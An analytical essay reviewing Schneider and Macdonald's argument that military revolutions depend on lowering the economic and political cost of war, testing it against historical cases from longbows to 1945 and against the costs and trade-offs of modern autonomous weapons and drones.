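# Schneider and Macdonald on Cost, Military Revolutions and Autonomous Weapons

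## What the article claims and what it was answering

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that new weapons change which states hold military power when those weapons reduce the money and political support needed to sustain a war. In their view, greater speed, range or precision alone rarely has this effect. Their article, "Looking Back to Look Forward: Autonomous Systems, Military Revolutions, and the Importance of Cost", was published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. It appeared online on 24 January 2023, according to Walker Mills in *Sea Control 450*, a podcast episode on which Schneider discussed it. Schneider, a former US Air Force officer, is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Macdonald is a research professor at the University of Denver who has also worked on security policy for the New Zealand government.

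Schneider and Macdonald write about autonomous systems, by which they mean any platform or munition that can do some of its mission without direct human intervention. This includes sea mines, cruise missiles and reconnaissance satellites as well as drones, such as the remotely piloted aircraft that the United States flew over Afghanistan. They say little about artificial intelligence itself.

Officials and strategists had been calling autonomous systems revolutionary for years. Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2017 that he was starting to believe they would change the nature of war as well as the way states wage it. Even the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019), which urged caution, forecast an "Autonomous Revolution" that would merge the industrial and information ages. Schneider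 and Macdonald complain that nobody had settled what made these systems revolutionary. Some enthusiasts pointed to faster decisions, others to longer reach or to aircraft that could watch a target all day, and others simply wanted machines for dull or dangerous jobs. With no theory to choose among these, the Pentagon spread its money across many kinds of system and hoped that one would prove decisive, which Schneider and Macdonald regard as an expensive way to hedge.

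### Military revolutions and the cost of war

Schneider and Macdonald borrow their two main terms from the military historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox. Murray and Knox use "military revolution" to mean a change that remakes society and the state as well as armies, and so alters how much military power a state can create and use. One of their examples is the French Revolution, which involved no new weapon. In the 1790s the new government put citizens and their goods at the state's disposal for as long as the war lasted, and the French army tripled in size in less than a year.

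A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a smaller change in how forces fight that gives one side a tactical or operational advantage, often a short-lived one. Germany's blitzkrieg, the fast combined use of tanks, aircraft and radio, is a standard case. It beat France in 1940, but Schneider (2023) points out in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Does Technology Win Wars?* that it did not let Germany hold its conquests once the United States committed men and material to retaking Europe. Murray compared military revolutions to earthquakes and RMAs to the shocks before and after them.

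Schneider and Macdonald add cost to Knox and Murray's definition, which does not mention it. For them, a military revolution happens when a state uses some large change in society or technology to reduce the economic and political costs of fighting over time. This narrows the idea, and the French example fits it a little awkwardly, since mass conscription made wars bigger and far more dangerous for the states that fought them (Schneider and Macdonald acknowledge this). France gained a way to raise and replace soldiers that its enemies could not match until they mobilised their own populations. So a lower cost has to mean a lower cost than the enemy's for the same military effort, and the total may still rise.

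Economic cost is the money, material and labour a war uses. It includes a weapon's purchase price and the expense of maintaining it, running the networks it depends on and paying its crew. Political cost is the domestic support a government loses because of a war, together with the risk that a limited fight escalates into one the government did not want.

The first kind of cost leads to the second. A government that runs short of money for a war can raise taxes, let civilians go without goods or conscript them, all of which reduce public support. A government that has lost public support then finds it harder to raise more money and troops. Schneider's essay gives a medieval example. English kings who replaced knights with archers could field larger armies without imposing new taxes on the landowners who might turn against them.

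### A conditional recommendation

Schneider and Macdonald's advice therefore depends on the kind of war. For a war between great powers, they recommend large numbers of systems cheap enough to lose and replace. For limited coercion, where a government wants to force a concession without setting off a bigger war, they recommend costlier systems under close control.

The cheap systems are also meant to complement crewed forces. Schneider and Macdonald would rather use simple drones or missiles to make an enemy spend its interceptors than use a robot fighter jet to replace a pilot. They say autonomy may work best where it lowers the overall cost of a war, and "potentially" not where it substitutes for a crewed mission.

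People often reduce the argument to the claim that cheap mass replaces expensive platforms. Pentagon officials have come close to that position for their own reasons. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, was asking how many "exquisite" weapons (highly capable, expensive and therefore scarce ones) it would sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones if Congress failed to pass extra funding. Michael was talking about the budget, not this article. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Schneider argues that replacing all of America's expensive systems with cheap off-the-shelf technology is "not realistic", because many of them matter against a rival such as China. Schneider wants cheap sensors, communications relays, munitions and decoys alongside them.

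Still, it is understandable that some readers come away with the short version, because Schneider and Macdonald's closing paragraph drops the condition about the kind of war and calls cheap, mostly automated and ubiquitous systems the best use of the technology. The word "complement" also doesn't specify how many bombers or destroyers a country should give up to pay for the cheap systems, which is the question Michael was facing.

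### The arsenal they criticise

The United States had built something quite different. By the authors' count, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, the annual law in which Congress approves military programmes, authorised over $10 billion for autonomous systems:

| Category | Authorised, fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|
| Missiles | $6 billion |
| Unmanned platforms | $3.1 billion |
| Space systems | $1.3 billion |

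Together these came to about 1.5% of the year's budget, though the authors suspect that classified programmes would add to the total. More than half of the money went to missiles. Almost none of the platforms were autonomous in the everyday sense, since they needed a human operator at the controls, either within line of sight or over a satellite link. The Navy was also paying for underwater drones to find and clear mines. The Army had put most of its effort on ground systems into bomb disposal.

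An arsenal of this type keeps political cost down by keeping pilots out of danger, but it does much less to keep financial cost down. Schneider writes in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan fired $150,000 missiles from $30 million drones at insurgents who were making cheap bombs. Between 2000 and 2012, the number of US service members fell while the average cost of each rose by more than 60%.

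In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted $50 billion to scale up autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Two weeks earlier he had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes as a way to bring together and improve military drone operations. The $50 billion is a request for a special funding bill, while the fiscal 2020 figure is one year's authorisation, most of it for missiles, so the two don't show a fivefold increase. Even so, the earlier $3.1 billion a year for unmanned platforms is small compared with the new request.

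### Why the United States bought it

Schneider and Macdonald answer this in a book, *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (Oxford University Press, 2025). They ask why remotely controlled aircraft came to dominate the recent history of American unmanned weapons, when missiles and other munitions had dominated the earlier part. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the book, they reject explanations based on capacity or structure and look instead to what people in the Pentagon believed and which service they belonged to.

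Service identity comes first. At the book's launch in March 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript, Schneider called it the number one reason the military buys some technologies over others. Each service has an idea of what it is for, usually tied to a crewed machine, and favours new technology that fits that idea. The Air Force identifies with strategic air power, so it favours drones that behave like aircraft, including an AI-driven fighter that Schneider does not think it needs. The Navy has the strongest identity in Schneider and Macdonald's account and has been the hardest to change. Its plan for a carrier-launched strike drone became an uncrewed tanker that refuels other aircraft.

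The second factor is the belief in military revolutions, so the article partly criticizes the vocabulary it uses. The main promoter of that belief was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank at the Pentagon that closed in March 2025. Marshall had no real budget for buying weapons, but he built a network by teaching and encouraging junior officers, civilians and academics, some of whom, including Bob Work, rose to senior positions. Carl Rhodes, in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army's research centre, writes that Marshall's office also translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s, which helped Americans frame the idea of a technological revolution in war.

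The third is casualty aversion. Officers who had fought in Vietnam concluded that the public stops supporting a war as American deaths mount, and they taught this to the next generation. Schneider, who joined the Air Force in 2005, learned it in training as an established fact. Later research qualified this conclusion, finding that Americans mind casualties most when they do not believe in the war or expect to lose it, but the doctrine did not change. Macdonald explains that people hold beliefs they formed in battle more firmly than beliefs they learned in a seminar, which was Marshall's problem.

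The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed which of the two beliefs had more influence. Marshall's followers had been well placed to reshape the force around long-range precision strike against a major power. Instead, the United States spent two decades fighting insurgencies, and commanders wanted aircraft that could circle for hours without risking a pilot, as the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, could.

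The book's diagnosis differs somewhat from the article's. In the article, Schneider and Macdonald put much of the blame on RMA thinking, which led planners to expect short wars and buy weapons for the opening attack. In the book, casualty aversion becomes more influential than RMA thinking after 2001, and service identity matters more than either.

Schneider and Macdonald interviewed senior decision-makers and studied military doctrine and historical sources, according to *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, New Books Network's page for an interview with them. Rhodes lists Work, the former defence secretary Bill Perry and the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall among the people they spoke to. They then used process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step and checking at each step whether the supposed cause was at work. The method suits a question about a single country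 where no experiment is possible, but it relies on the memories of people who have reason to think their own ideas mattered.

Wes Hutto, a scholar of drone warfare, reviewed *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the US Air Force's Air University and is not persuaded that individuals mattered so much. The book focuses on them, but to Hutto, Vietnam, the Gulf War and 11 September seem to have had most of the influence. Advocates failed when their favoured technology did not suit the circumstances. Hutto asks whether the "hand" or historical accident is to blame for the arsenal's faults, and finds no answer in the book.

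Schneider and Macdonald's remarks at the Hoover Institution launch lend some support to this. Macdonald said that Marshall twice came close to getting his way but that events prevented it, and Schneider thought that General Atomics, the maker of the Predator, would probably have failed without 11 September. The war explains when the money arrived better than it explains why services fighting the same war bought such different things. Identity helps explain that difference, though Schneider concedes that the Navy was also further from the ground fighting. Rhodes would have liked more on operational demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could keep watch for longer than crewed aircraft could. The CIA, which the book hardly discusses, was an early developer of the Predator and had no fighter-pilot tradition to protect, so demand may well deserve more of the credit.

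In their 2023 article, Schneider and Macdonald told states to choose weapons by their effect on the cost of war. In their 2025 book, as the Hoover Institution's report on its launch summarises it, they disputed that such choices rest purely on rational cost-benefit analysis. The two positions are in tension but compatible, since one can hold that a government should choose by cost and still accept that beliefs and service loyalties have often counted for more. Political cost did shape the arsenal, through an outdated belief about casualties, but economic cost carried much less weight. When a member of the launch audience asked why simple economics did not settle the matter, Schneider cited the article and said that the RMA theorists had dreamed of winning in two weeks.

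If the book is right, a sound argument about cost will not change what the services buy until someone inside a service adopts it and it fits that service's identity. In 2025, Schneider bet on the Marine Corps, which gets its budget through the Navy.

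## How weapons changed the cost of war in the historical cases

Schneider and Macdonald base their argument about cost on European and American wars between the fourteenth century and 1945. They take the cases from other historians and cover most of them in only a paragraph or two. Useful questions about each case are what changed, whose costs rose or fell, and whether the side with the lower costs won.

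### Longbows and pikes

Until about 1300, armoured cavalry decided most big European battles. Over the next 150 years, foot soldiers took over that role. A pikeman or an archer could hit a horseman before the horseman reached him, and the English longbow could pierce armour. Schneider and Macdonald accept this, but they think these weapons mattered most because they were cheap, so a ruler could field more men for the same money.

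Schneider and Macdonald take their prices from Rogers's *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (1993). An English pound had 20 shillings (s), and a shilling had 12 pence (d).

| Equipment | Price | In pence | Knight's price divided by this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, mid-thirteenth century | £32 | 7,680 | 1 |
| Bowman, early fifteenth century | £1 6s 8d | 320 | 24 |
| Crossbowman, early fifteenth century | 15s 4d | 184 | about 42 |

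These ratios are less reliable than they look. They compare prices about 150 years apart, during which both armour and the value of money changed. The knight's £32 also includes three horses, while the bowman in the table has none. Many English archers rode to the battlefield and then fought on foot, and Rogers gives £2 as the price of an archer's horse. Adding that brings the archer's total to £3 6s 8d and cuts the ratio from 24 to just under 10. A knight would probably have spent £20 or more on his horses, so much of the saving came from doing without them and had little to do with the bow.

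Soldiers also buy equipment only once, whereas Schneider and Macdonald are interested in what it costs to keep a war going. Wages are a better guide to that. In 1326 an English knight earned 2s a day, 12 times the 2d paid to an ordinary foot soldier. A mounted archer earned nearly £10 a year, while a knight paid every day of the year would have earned £36 10s, about four times as much. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than a ratio of 24 would imply.

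These figures don't include training. An archer needed years of practice to build the strength for a war bow. The bows recovered from the Tudor warship *Mary Rose* took between 100 and 180 pounds of force to draw, and the skeletons of the archers on board had twisted spines and compressed left forearms. England had built up a supply of such men during decades of war with the Scots and the Welsh. France tried several times to do the same and failed. Although archers were cheap to equip, they were therefore slow to replace, which matters in a long war.

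The English victories are also odd evidence for the value of numbers, because the English usually had fewer men. Allen and Leeson (2015) report in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* that about 8,000 English soldiers beat some 15,000 Scots at Halidon Hill in 1333. At Crécy in 1346, the French army was roughly three times the size of the English one. Rogers attributes these victories to the power of the bow and to the way archers fought alongside dismounted men-at-arms (heavily armoured soldiers who normally rode), both of which are advantages in performance.

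Flanders is a better example of how cheap infantry made larger armies possible. At Courtrai in 1302, the county fielded a larger army than the kingdom of France and destroyed the French cavalry. But the Flemings had chosen swampy ground where horses struggled, and the French beat them on different terrain in 1304 and 1328.

### Why France and Scotland did without the longbow

Schneider and Macdonald cite Allen and Leeson to show that England's stable rulers could arm large parts of the population with a cheap weapon. This reading is fair but incomplete, because the weapon's cheapness has a second role in Allen and Leeson's explanation, one that works against the cost argument.

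Allen and Leeson ask why the French and the Scots kept the crossbow even though the longbow was a better weapon and they repeatedly lost to it. They argue that longbows were easy to make and only useful to a ruler who trained large numbers of his subjects to shoot. A noble who wanted the throne could then recruit those subjects for a rebellion. Every ruler therefore had to weigh safety from foreign armies against safety from his own nobles, and only England was stable enough for its kings to take the risk. Allen and Leeson support this with evidence on political stability, reliance on missile weapons and relative wealth, across countries and over time.

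So their paper supports a political-cost account of who adopted the longbow. It gives much less support to the idea that a low price made the weapon revolutionary. In France and Scotland the low price was part of the reason to refuse it. And since Allen and Leeson regard the longbow as better than the crossbow as well as cheaper, its success can't tell us how much the price contributed. (Rogers's figures make a crossbowman's outfit the cheaper of the two, but they give him a padded jacket where the bowman has plated body armour, so they don't settle the price of the weapons.)

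Rogers gives direct evidence of the French fear, reporting that Charles VI gave up on training everyone with the bow once he realised that the archers, if they ever gathered, would be stronger than the princes and nobles. In England, the rebels of 1381, who were angry about poll taxes, generally carried longbows. Their leader had served in France, and they got the tax abolished. From the 1340s the House of Commons was also agreeing to new taxes only in return for political concessions. Rogers thinks this was partly related to the military importance of commoners, although he says the connection isn't simple. Schneider's claim that archers spared English kings from taxing powerful landowners may be right for a single campaign, but over a century of war those kings still had to ask for a great deal of money from people who now had weapons.

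### Cannon against the angled fortress

Cannon were expensive, but they could make conquest cheaper. Early in the fourteenth century the French writer Pierre Dubois complained that a king could hardly take a castle in less than a year, and that doing so cost him more than the castle was worth. The first guns did little to change this. In 1353 a small gun cost 13s 4d, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older kind of siege engine, but it could not knock down a wall. Rouen held out against large English guns for nearly six months in 1418 and 1419 and surrendered because its people were starving.

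Rogers dates the real change in artillery to between 1400 and 1430. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels, which made shots faster and more accurate. They learned to build big guns from long iron staves bound with hoops, like a wooden cask. Powder makers began forming gunpowder into grains, which burned faster. Better smelting made iron cheaper, gunsmiths' services also became cheaper, and the price of cannon fell by about a third. Harfleur, which had resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, surrendered to the French in 1449 after seventeen days of bombardment. The next year the French took about a hundred English strongpoints, most of which surrendered without a siege.

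Artillery was still a weapon for rich states. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on it as on bows, lances and other traditional arms. Large kingdoms used their guns to take control of outlying regions, collected taxes there, and bought more guns with the money.

England had cheap archers in the Hundred Years' War but lost. By 1453 France, which was larger and had more expensive weapons, had driven the English out of nearly all their French territory. This counts against the idea that cheap weapons win long wars. It is less of a problem for Schneider and Macdonald's claim, which is about the cost of the whole war, because a gun that takes a town in seventeen days saves months of wages and food. They don't make this argument, though it may be the best one available to them. They say only that cannon spread as they became cheaper and easier to use.

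Weapon prices continued to fall for centuries. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, compared the prices of artillery, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If a gun's price falls faster than the cost of its inputs, and gunmakers are competing with one another, they must be producing more from the same inputs. Hoffman found rapid, sustained productivity growth well before the industrial revolution.

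Hoffman adds that one would ideally measure the cost of reaching a given level of military effectiveness, rather than the cost of making a gun. Schneider and Macdonald need that figure to support their argument, but they don't have it for any of their cases. Because cheaper guns helped every western European state at about the same time, they don't explain why one European state beat another. They do help explain how Europeans overtook the Ottomans and the Chinese, along with the tax systems and military organisation that Hoffman also credits.

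Military engineers responded to the cannon with the trace italienne, a fortress with angled bastions, broad ditches and low, thick ramparts that could absorb shot. The design spread from the 1520s, and attackers now needed more guns and more men for longer. According to *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, wars tended to become series of sieges that lasted for years, often without a clear result.

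Fortifications were expensive for the defender too. Schneider and Macdonald retell the historian Geoffrey Parker's account of Siena, an Italian republic that began a large programme of new fortifications in 1553. Labour, money and materials were scarce, and the work was half done when an enemy invaded in 1554. Siena had spent so much on walls that it could not afford an army to relieve the city or a fleet to help its ports. It surrendered, and Florence eventually annexed it.

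Siena shows that a state can ruin itself by buying a good technology it cannot afford. The fortress raised the cost of war for both sides, which gave the advantage to the side that could bear the increase. One could still argue that it raised the attacker's costs by more than the defender's. That is plausible for a finished fortress with a garrison, but Schneider and Macdonald give no figures, and Siena never finished its walls.

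### Mass armies and industrial war

After the French Revolution, states that could conscript their citizens had far larger armies and spent far more on them. They also depended more on public loyalty, since a population that turned against the government could now bring it down.

Prussia fits the thesis best. A large standing army like France's would have been hard for it to fund and politically difficult, so it relied on reservists, who lived as civilians until a war began. The telegraph carried the order to mobilise and the railways carried the men to the front. Historians often credit Prussia's victories to the needle gun, a rifle that soldiers could reload quickly while lying down. Schneider and Macdonald give more weight to the railways and the telegraph. They quote the historian Dennis Showalter, who thought the war ministry's real achievement was to use limited resources efficiently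 without destabilising Prussian society. In this case, technology did reduce what Prussia paid for an army of a given size, compared with France.

Prussia's quick victories don't show that lower costs win long wars. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and defeated France's main armies within about three months in 1870. Railways and telegraphs made mobilisation faster as well as cheaper, and in such short wars the speed may have mattered more than the savings. By 1914 the other continental powers had their own reservists and railway timetables, and Germany's fast mobilisation led to a stalemate.

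In the American Civil War both sides had rifles, railways and telegraphs. Schneider and Macdonald quote the historian Mark Grimsley, who says that whenever Ulysses Grant moved his army around the Confederate flank, he depended on the federal government's ability to pay for ships and supplies. Grimsley says that only the North worked out how to mobilise its resources without ruinous economic and political consequences. Good public finance and a bigger economy, rather than these technologies, reduced the North's political costs. Schneider and Macdonald say something similar about Britain, which had the best system of war finance in Europe during the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France.

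The world wars follow the same pattern. In World War I, machine guns, bolt-action rifles and heavier artillery produced trench warfare, and the Allies won because they could bring up more men and material. In World War II, blitzkrieg could not make up for the Allies' greater resources.

Schneider and Macdonald also mention the atomic bomb, which they say helped decide the war in the Pacific through "mass firepower". They don't explain how this fits their argument. The bomb came from one of the most expensive weapons programmes of the war, and its effect came from its lethality, a quality they say rarely brings lasting advantage. They could reply that it spared the United States the political cost of invading Japan, but they would have to argue for that.

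### Wealth, cheapness and the definition of a revolution

A state's staying power is roughly the resources it can draw on divided by what the war costs it each month. A state can last longer by having more to spend or by spending less. Prussia's reservists and France's siege guns reduced spending, at least for a given result. The Union and the Allies had more to spend. Their victories are evidence that resources matter in a long war, but they are little help in deciding which weapons to buy, because a rich country can afford to win with expensive ones.

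The definition is also a problem, because Schneider and Macdonald count lower costs as part of what makes a military revolution, then conclude from history that revolutions work by lowering costs. If a weapon changed the balance of power without making war cheaper, they could call it an RMA rather than a military revolution, so no case would ever count against them. To avoid this, they could identify revolutions by some other test, such as a lasting shift in which states hold power, and then check whether costs fell first. On that test, the atomic bomb and the costly fortress are at least awkward for their argument.

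The choice of cases adds to this difficulty, because Schneider and Macdonald say most about what particular weapons cost when they discuss the longbow and the trace italienne, which may not be military revolutions at all. They acknowledge in their sixteenth note that two leading lists of military revolutions omit both. Knox and Murray's list begins in the seventeenth century, and the military historian Max Boot's is similar. The note also places the trace italienne in the period before gunpowder, although the fortress was designed to withstand cannon. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich includes both cases in his list, but he lists RMAs. Rogers has used both labels. In 1993 he called the rise of infantry a military revolution, but in *As if a new sun had arisen*, his chapter in a 2001 book that Knox and Murray edited, he called England's transformation under Edward III an RMA.

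Schneider and Macdonald's best reply is to drop the argument about labels and defend a more modest claim, that long wars usually go to the side that can keep paying for them and keep its people willing to fight. Rogers says much the same about medieval war, where victory often went to whoever had money left at the end. Most of the cases, from Siena to 1945, fit this claim, and it is a fair criticism of planners who think only about the opening battle. But it doesn't establish that cheaper weapons are the best way to sustain a long war, and only some of the cases bear on that question.

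The historical cases give good reason to expect that enemies will copy or counter an advantage in speed or range from autonomous systems, as engineers countered the cannon within about a century. They also give reason to distrust purchase prices, which leave out the archer's years of practice and the gunner's very expensive powder. Governments can't learn from these cases which technology to back. In *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter on lessons from unmanned systems, Schneider lists the longbow and the trace italienne among the technologies that brought battlefield advantages, but calls picking the right ones a "complicated set of guesses".

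We can't tell from the historical cases whether autonomy will make war cheaper, because each past saving had a different source. Medieval rulers saved on warhorses and knights' wages, the French crown saved by shortening sieges by months, and Prussia saved by sending soldiers home between wars. To make war cheaper, an autonomous weapon would have to eliminate a comparable expense, such as crews, and cost less than that to build, connect and maintain.

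## How the design of an autonomous weapon sets its cost

Schneider and Macdonald argue that the cost of an autonomous weapon depends on what its buyer wants it to do. A simple sea mine needs no crew or network once laid, while a drone that sends live video to the other side of the world needs satellites and a crew on the ground to fly it. Speed, range, and persistent, precise targeting each require different parts and people.

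### Speed

A force that finds and attacks targets faster than its enemy can react has an advantage, and Schneider and Macdonald accept that this can decide a short war. To gain this speed, a military connects many sensors to data-processing centres and automates steps that people used to perform. The fastest arrangement puts the sensor and the weapon on one machine and lets the machine decide when to fire.

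The networks are expensive, and an enemy can jam or hack them. Schneider and Macdonald's example is the Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme to link light armoured vehicles with drones and other equipment. Schneider writes elsewhere that the programme failed partly because the Army cared more about the vehicles and underfunded the network. Delegating decisions to the machine also makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely, because it removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

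Schneider and Macdonald suggest protecting the network with large numbers of cheap relays and sensors, so that it keeps working after the enemy destroys some of them. This makes economic sense only if a new relay costs less than the weapon that destroyed the old one. That is easy against expensive missiles but harder against jamming, since one jammer can disable many relays and keep working.

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 gives some idea of what speed achieves. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites an official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but Steckler concludes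 that this did not bring strategic success. The software helped people choose targets and was not itself an autonomous weapon, but the result is what Schneider and Macdonald would expect.

### Range

Long range allows a surprise attack and keeps the attacker's people far from danger, but it requires a more powerful engine, more fuel and better guidance. Keeping a human in control over that distance also requires a satellite link and staff to run it.

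A missile avoids some of these costs because nobody has to bring it home, maintain it and send it out again. But missiles have become expensive too. Schneider and Macdonald put the AIM-120D, an American air-to-air missile, at more than $2 million, and the Tomahawk cruise missile at $1 million to $1.8 million. They cite no source for either price, so both are best treated as rough. They attribute most of the expense to guidance systems, which help a missile get past defences and let its users change the target late.

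### Persistence and precision

The longer a drone can watch a target, the more precisely it can strike. The MQ-9 Reaper can keep watching because its crew works on the ground and can hand over to colleagues mid-mission. The crew members are safer and better rested, but the government still has to pay them. The Reaper therefore doesn't bring the saving that medieval rulers made by replacing knights with archers.

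Leaving out the cockpit can make an aircraft cheaper. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) compares the crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane, which costs $17 million, with the similarly capable Predator drone, which costs just over $4 million. Larger drones with better sensors can cost far more. The US Navy drone that Iran shot down in 2019 was worth $130 million. A military can afford only a few aircraft at that price, so losing one leaves a large gap in its surveillance.

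Training adds to the cost, as it did for the longbow. Steckler says Army operators of the more advanced drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions. The Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks, but soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

### Control or cheapness

Schneider and Macdonald's central trade-off is between political and economic cost. Human control lowers political cost because an operator can call off a strike if civilians appear or the crisis changes. But the communication links, sensors and crews needed for that control raise economic cost. Operators have less control over cheaper autonomous weapons, which leave more to the machine.

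Many of Ukraine's small drones cost less than $1,000, but most of them depend on a human pilot. Steckler explains that full autonomy would need more computing power and battery capacity than such small aircraft can carry. The best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on the processors that fit in a drone than in the laboratory. Partial autonomy is much cheaper, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the trade-off implies.

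The trade-off works better for weapons with simple tasks, because autonomy is cheap for those tasks and gets expensive when the machine has to replace a person's judgement. The Iranian Shahed-136, for example, is a one-way attack drone that explodes on impact. In its basic form it flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it needs no pilot, but nobody can redirect it if the target moves or a school bus stops beside it.

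### Why survivability can defeat the purpose

Survivability is a weapon's ability to avoid or withstand attack and return from its mission. Schneider and Macdonald think that designing drones for survivability to save money can be counterproductive. A drone that is meant to come back needs controls for the return flight, sensors to detect an attack and some means of evading it. These features make it expensive, so the military buys fewer, and commanders may then have to protect the drone with the crewed aircraft it was supposed to spare.

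Whether this is right depends on loss rates. Suppose a $20 million drone and a $5 million drone can do the same job. If the enemy shoots down the expensive one on 2% of its missions and the cheap one on 10%, the average loss per mission is $400,000 for the expensive drone and $500,000 for the cheap one, so survivability is worth its price. If the expensive drone's loss rate rises to 4%, its average loss rises to $800,000 per mission, and the cheap drone is the better buy. Loss rates are likely to be high against a great power with good air defences, and a country with a small fleet may also run out of aircraft before its factories can replace them.

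Schneider and Macdonald add that an expensive drone can become politically sensitive. The 2019 shootdown is evidence against this. Lin-Greenberg recounts that President Trump did not let the drone's $130 million price determine the response and stressed that "We had nobody in the drone". The United States responded with a cyber attack and launched no strikes.

### Two buying strategies

No design minimises both costs, which is why Schneider and Macdonald's advice depends on the kind of war.

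| | Limited coercion | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to reduce first | Political | Economic |
| What to buy | Strike systems with advanced sensors and guidance, possibly with remote crews | Large numbers of cheap sensors, decoys, drones and missiles |
| Human control | Close | Looser, with more left to the machine |
| Main task | Force a concession without starting a bigger war | Use up the enemy's missiles, and slow and confuse its forces |
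| Losses | Few | Heavy, with quick replacement |

The great-power strategy is meant to make the war more expensive for the enemy as well as cheaper for the buyer. A decoy raises the enemy's costs if the enemy fires a missile at it that costs more than the decoy, either because it can't tell the decoy from a real threat or because it can't risk ignoring it. Overlapping sensors have a similar effect, because the enemy has to find and destroy many of them before it can move unseen.

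Governments would find it hard to budget separately for limited crises and major wars, because they buy weapons years in advance and a limited crisis can grow into a major war. Schneider and Macdonald expect closely controlled systems to be of little use after the early stages of a major war, so a country facing China would need both these systems and less controlled ones. They also suggest that loss of control matters less once a conflict is bloody. That is doubtful for a war between nuclear powers, where each side would still have strong reasons to keep some targets off limits.

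### What a billion dollars buys

Developments Today's *The Air Force is crossing from prototype programs to planned fleet purchases* reports that the Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to begin buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, first estimated that each would cost about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026). An official has since said that the cost is below that estimate. If the price falls below $25 million, the request would cover around 40 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

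Cheaper jets of this type include the MQ-58 Valkyrie, which its maker now sells for $6 million to $8 million, according to Trevithick (2026) in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*. LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that engineers copied from the Shahed, is at the bottom of the range. The blog Live in the Future gives its price as $35,000, though a blog is weaker evidence than a budget document. The Switchblade, a small American drone that also explodes on its target, costs about $100,000, according to Steckler.

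| System | Price each | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, first batch | $25–30 million | 33–40 |
| MQ-58 Valkyrie | $6–8 million | 125–167 |
| Tomahawk | $1–1.8 million | 556–1,000 |
| Switchblade | about $100,000 | about 10,000 |
| LUCAS | about $35,000 | about 28,600 |

Even if a LUCAS really costs $70,000 rather than $35,000, $1 billion would buy more than 14,000 of them. But the number of aircraft doesn't show which purchase is better, and the fair comparison is the total cost of getting a particular job done. A CCA is meant to escort fighters, carry missiles and return, whereas a LUCAS is meant to hit a single target on the ground. Slow one-way drones can't escort a fighter in any quantity, and it would be wasteful to use a $25 million jet as a decoy if a $35,000 drone would draw the same missile.

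The purchase price also leaves out many costs. The $996.5 million includes some spare parts, so it slightly overstates the cost of the aircraft themselves. But it excludes the missiles the jets will fire, which may cost $2 million each, and about $1.37 billion for research and development in the same request. Testing typically takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Cheap drones also have costs beyond their purchase price. Steckler reports that the catapults that launch medium and larger drones in Ukraine break after roughly twenty launches, and that American forces don't yet have a supply system to store, track and move batteries and other parts in bulk.

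The country of manufacture also affects cost. One drone maker told CNN that building in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. That figure is probably an exaggeration, but wages alone differ by about ten to one. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000. A design that is cheap enough to be expendable when built in Ukraine may be too expensive to lose when built in the United States.

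### The evidence on political cost

Schneider and Macdonald cite Lin-Greenberg for the claim that uncrewed systems give leaders a less escalatory option in a crisis. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

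All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomacy and changes to later flights, such as keeping them further from the border. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have produced this split one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

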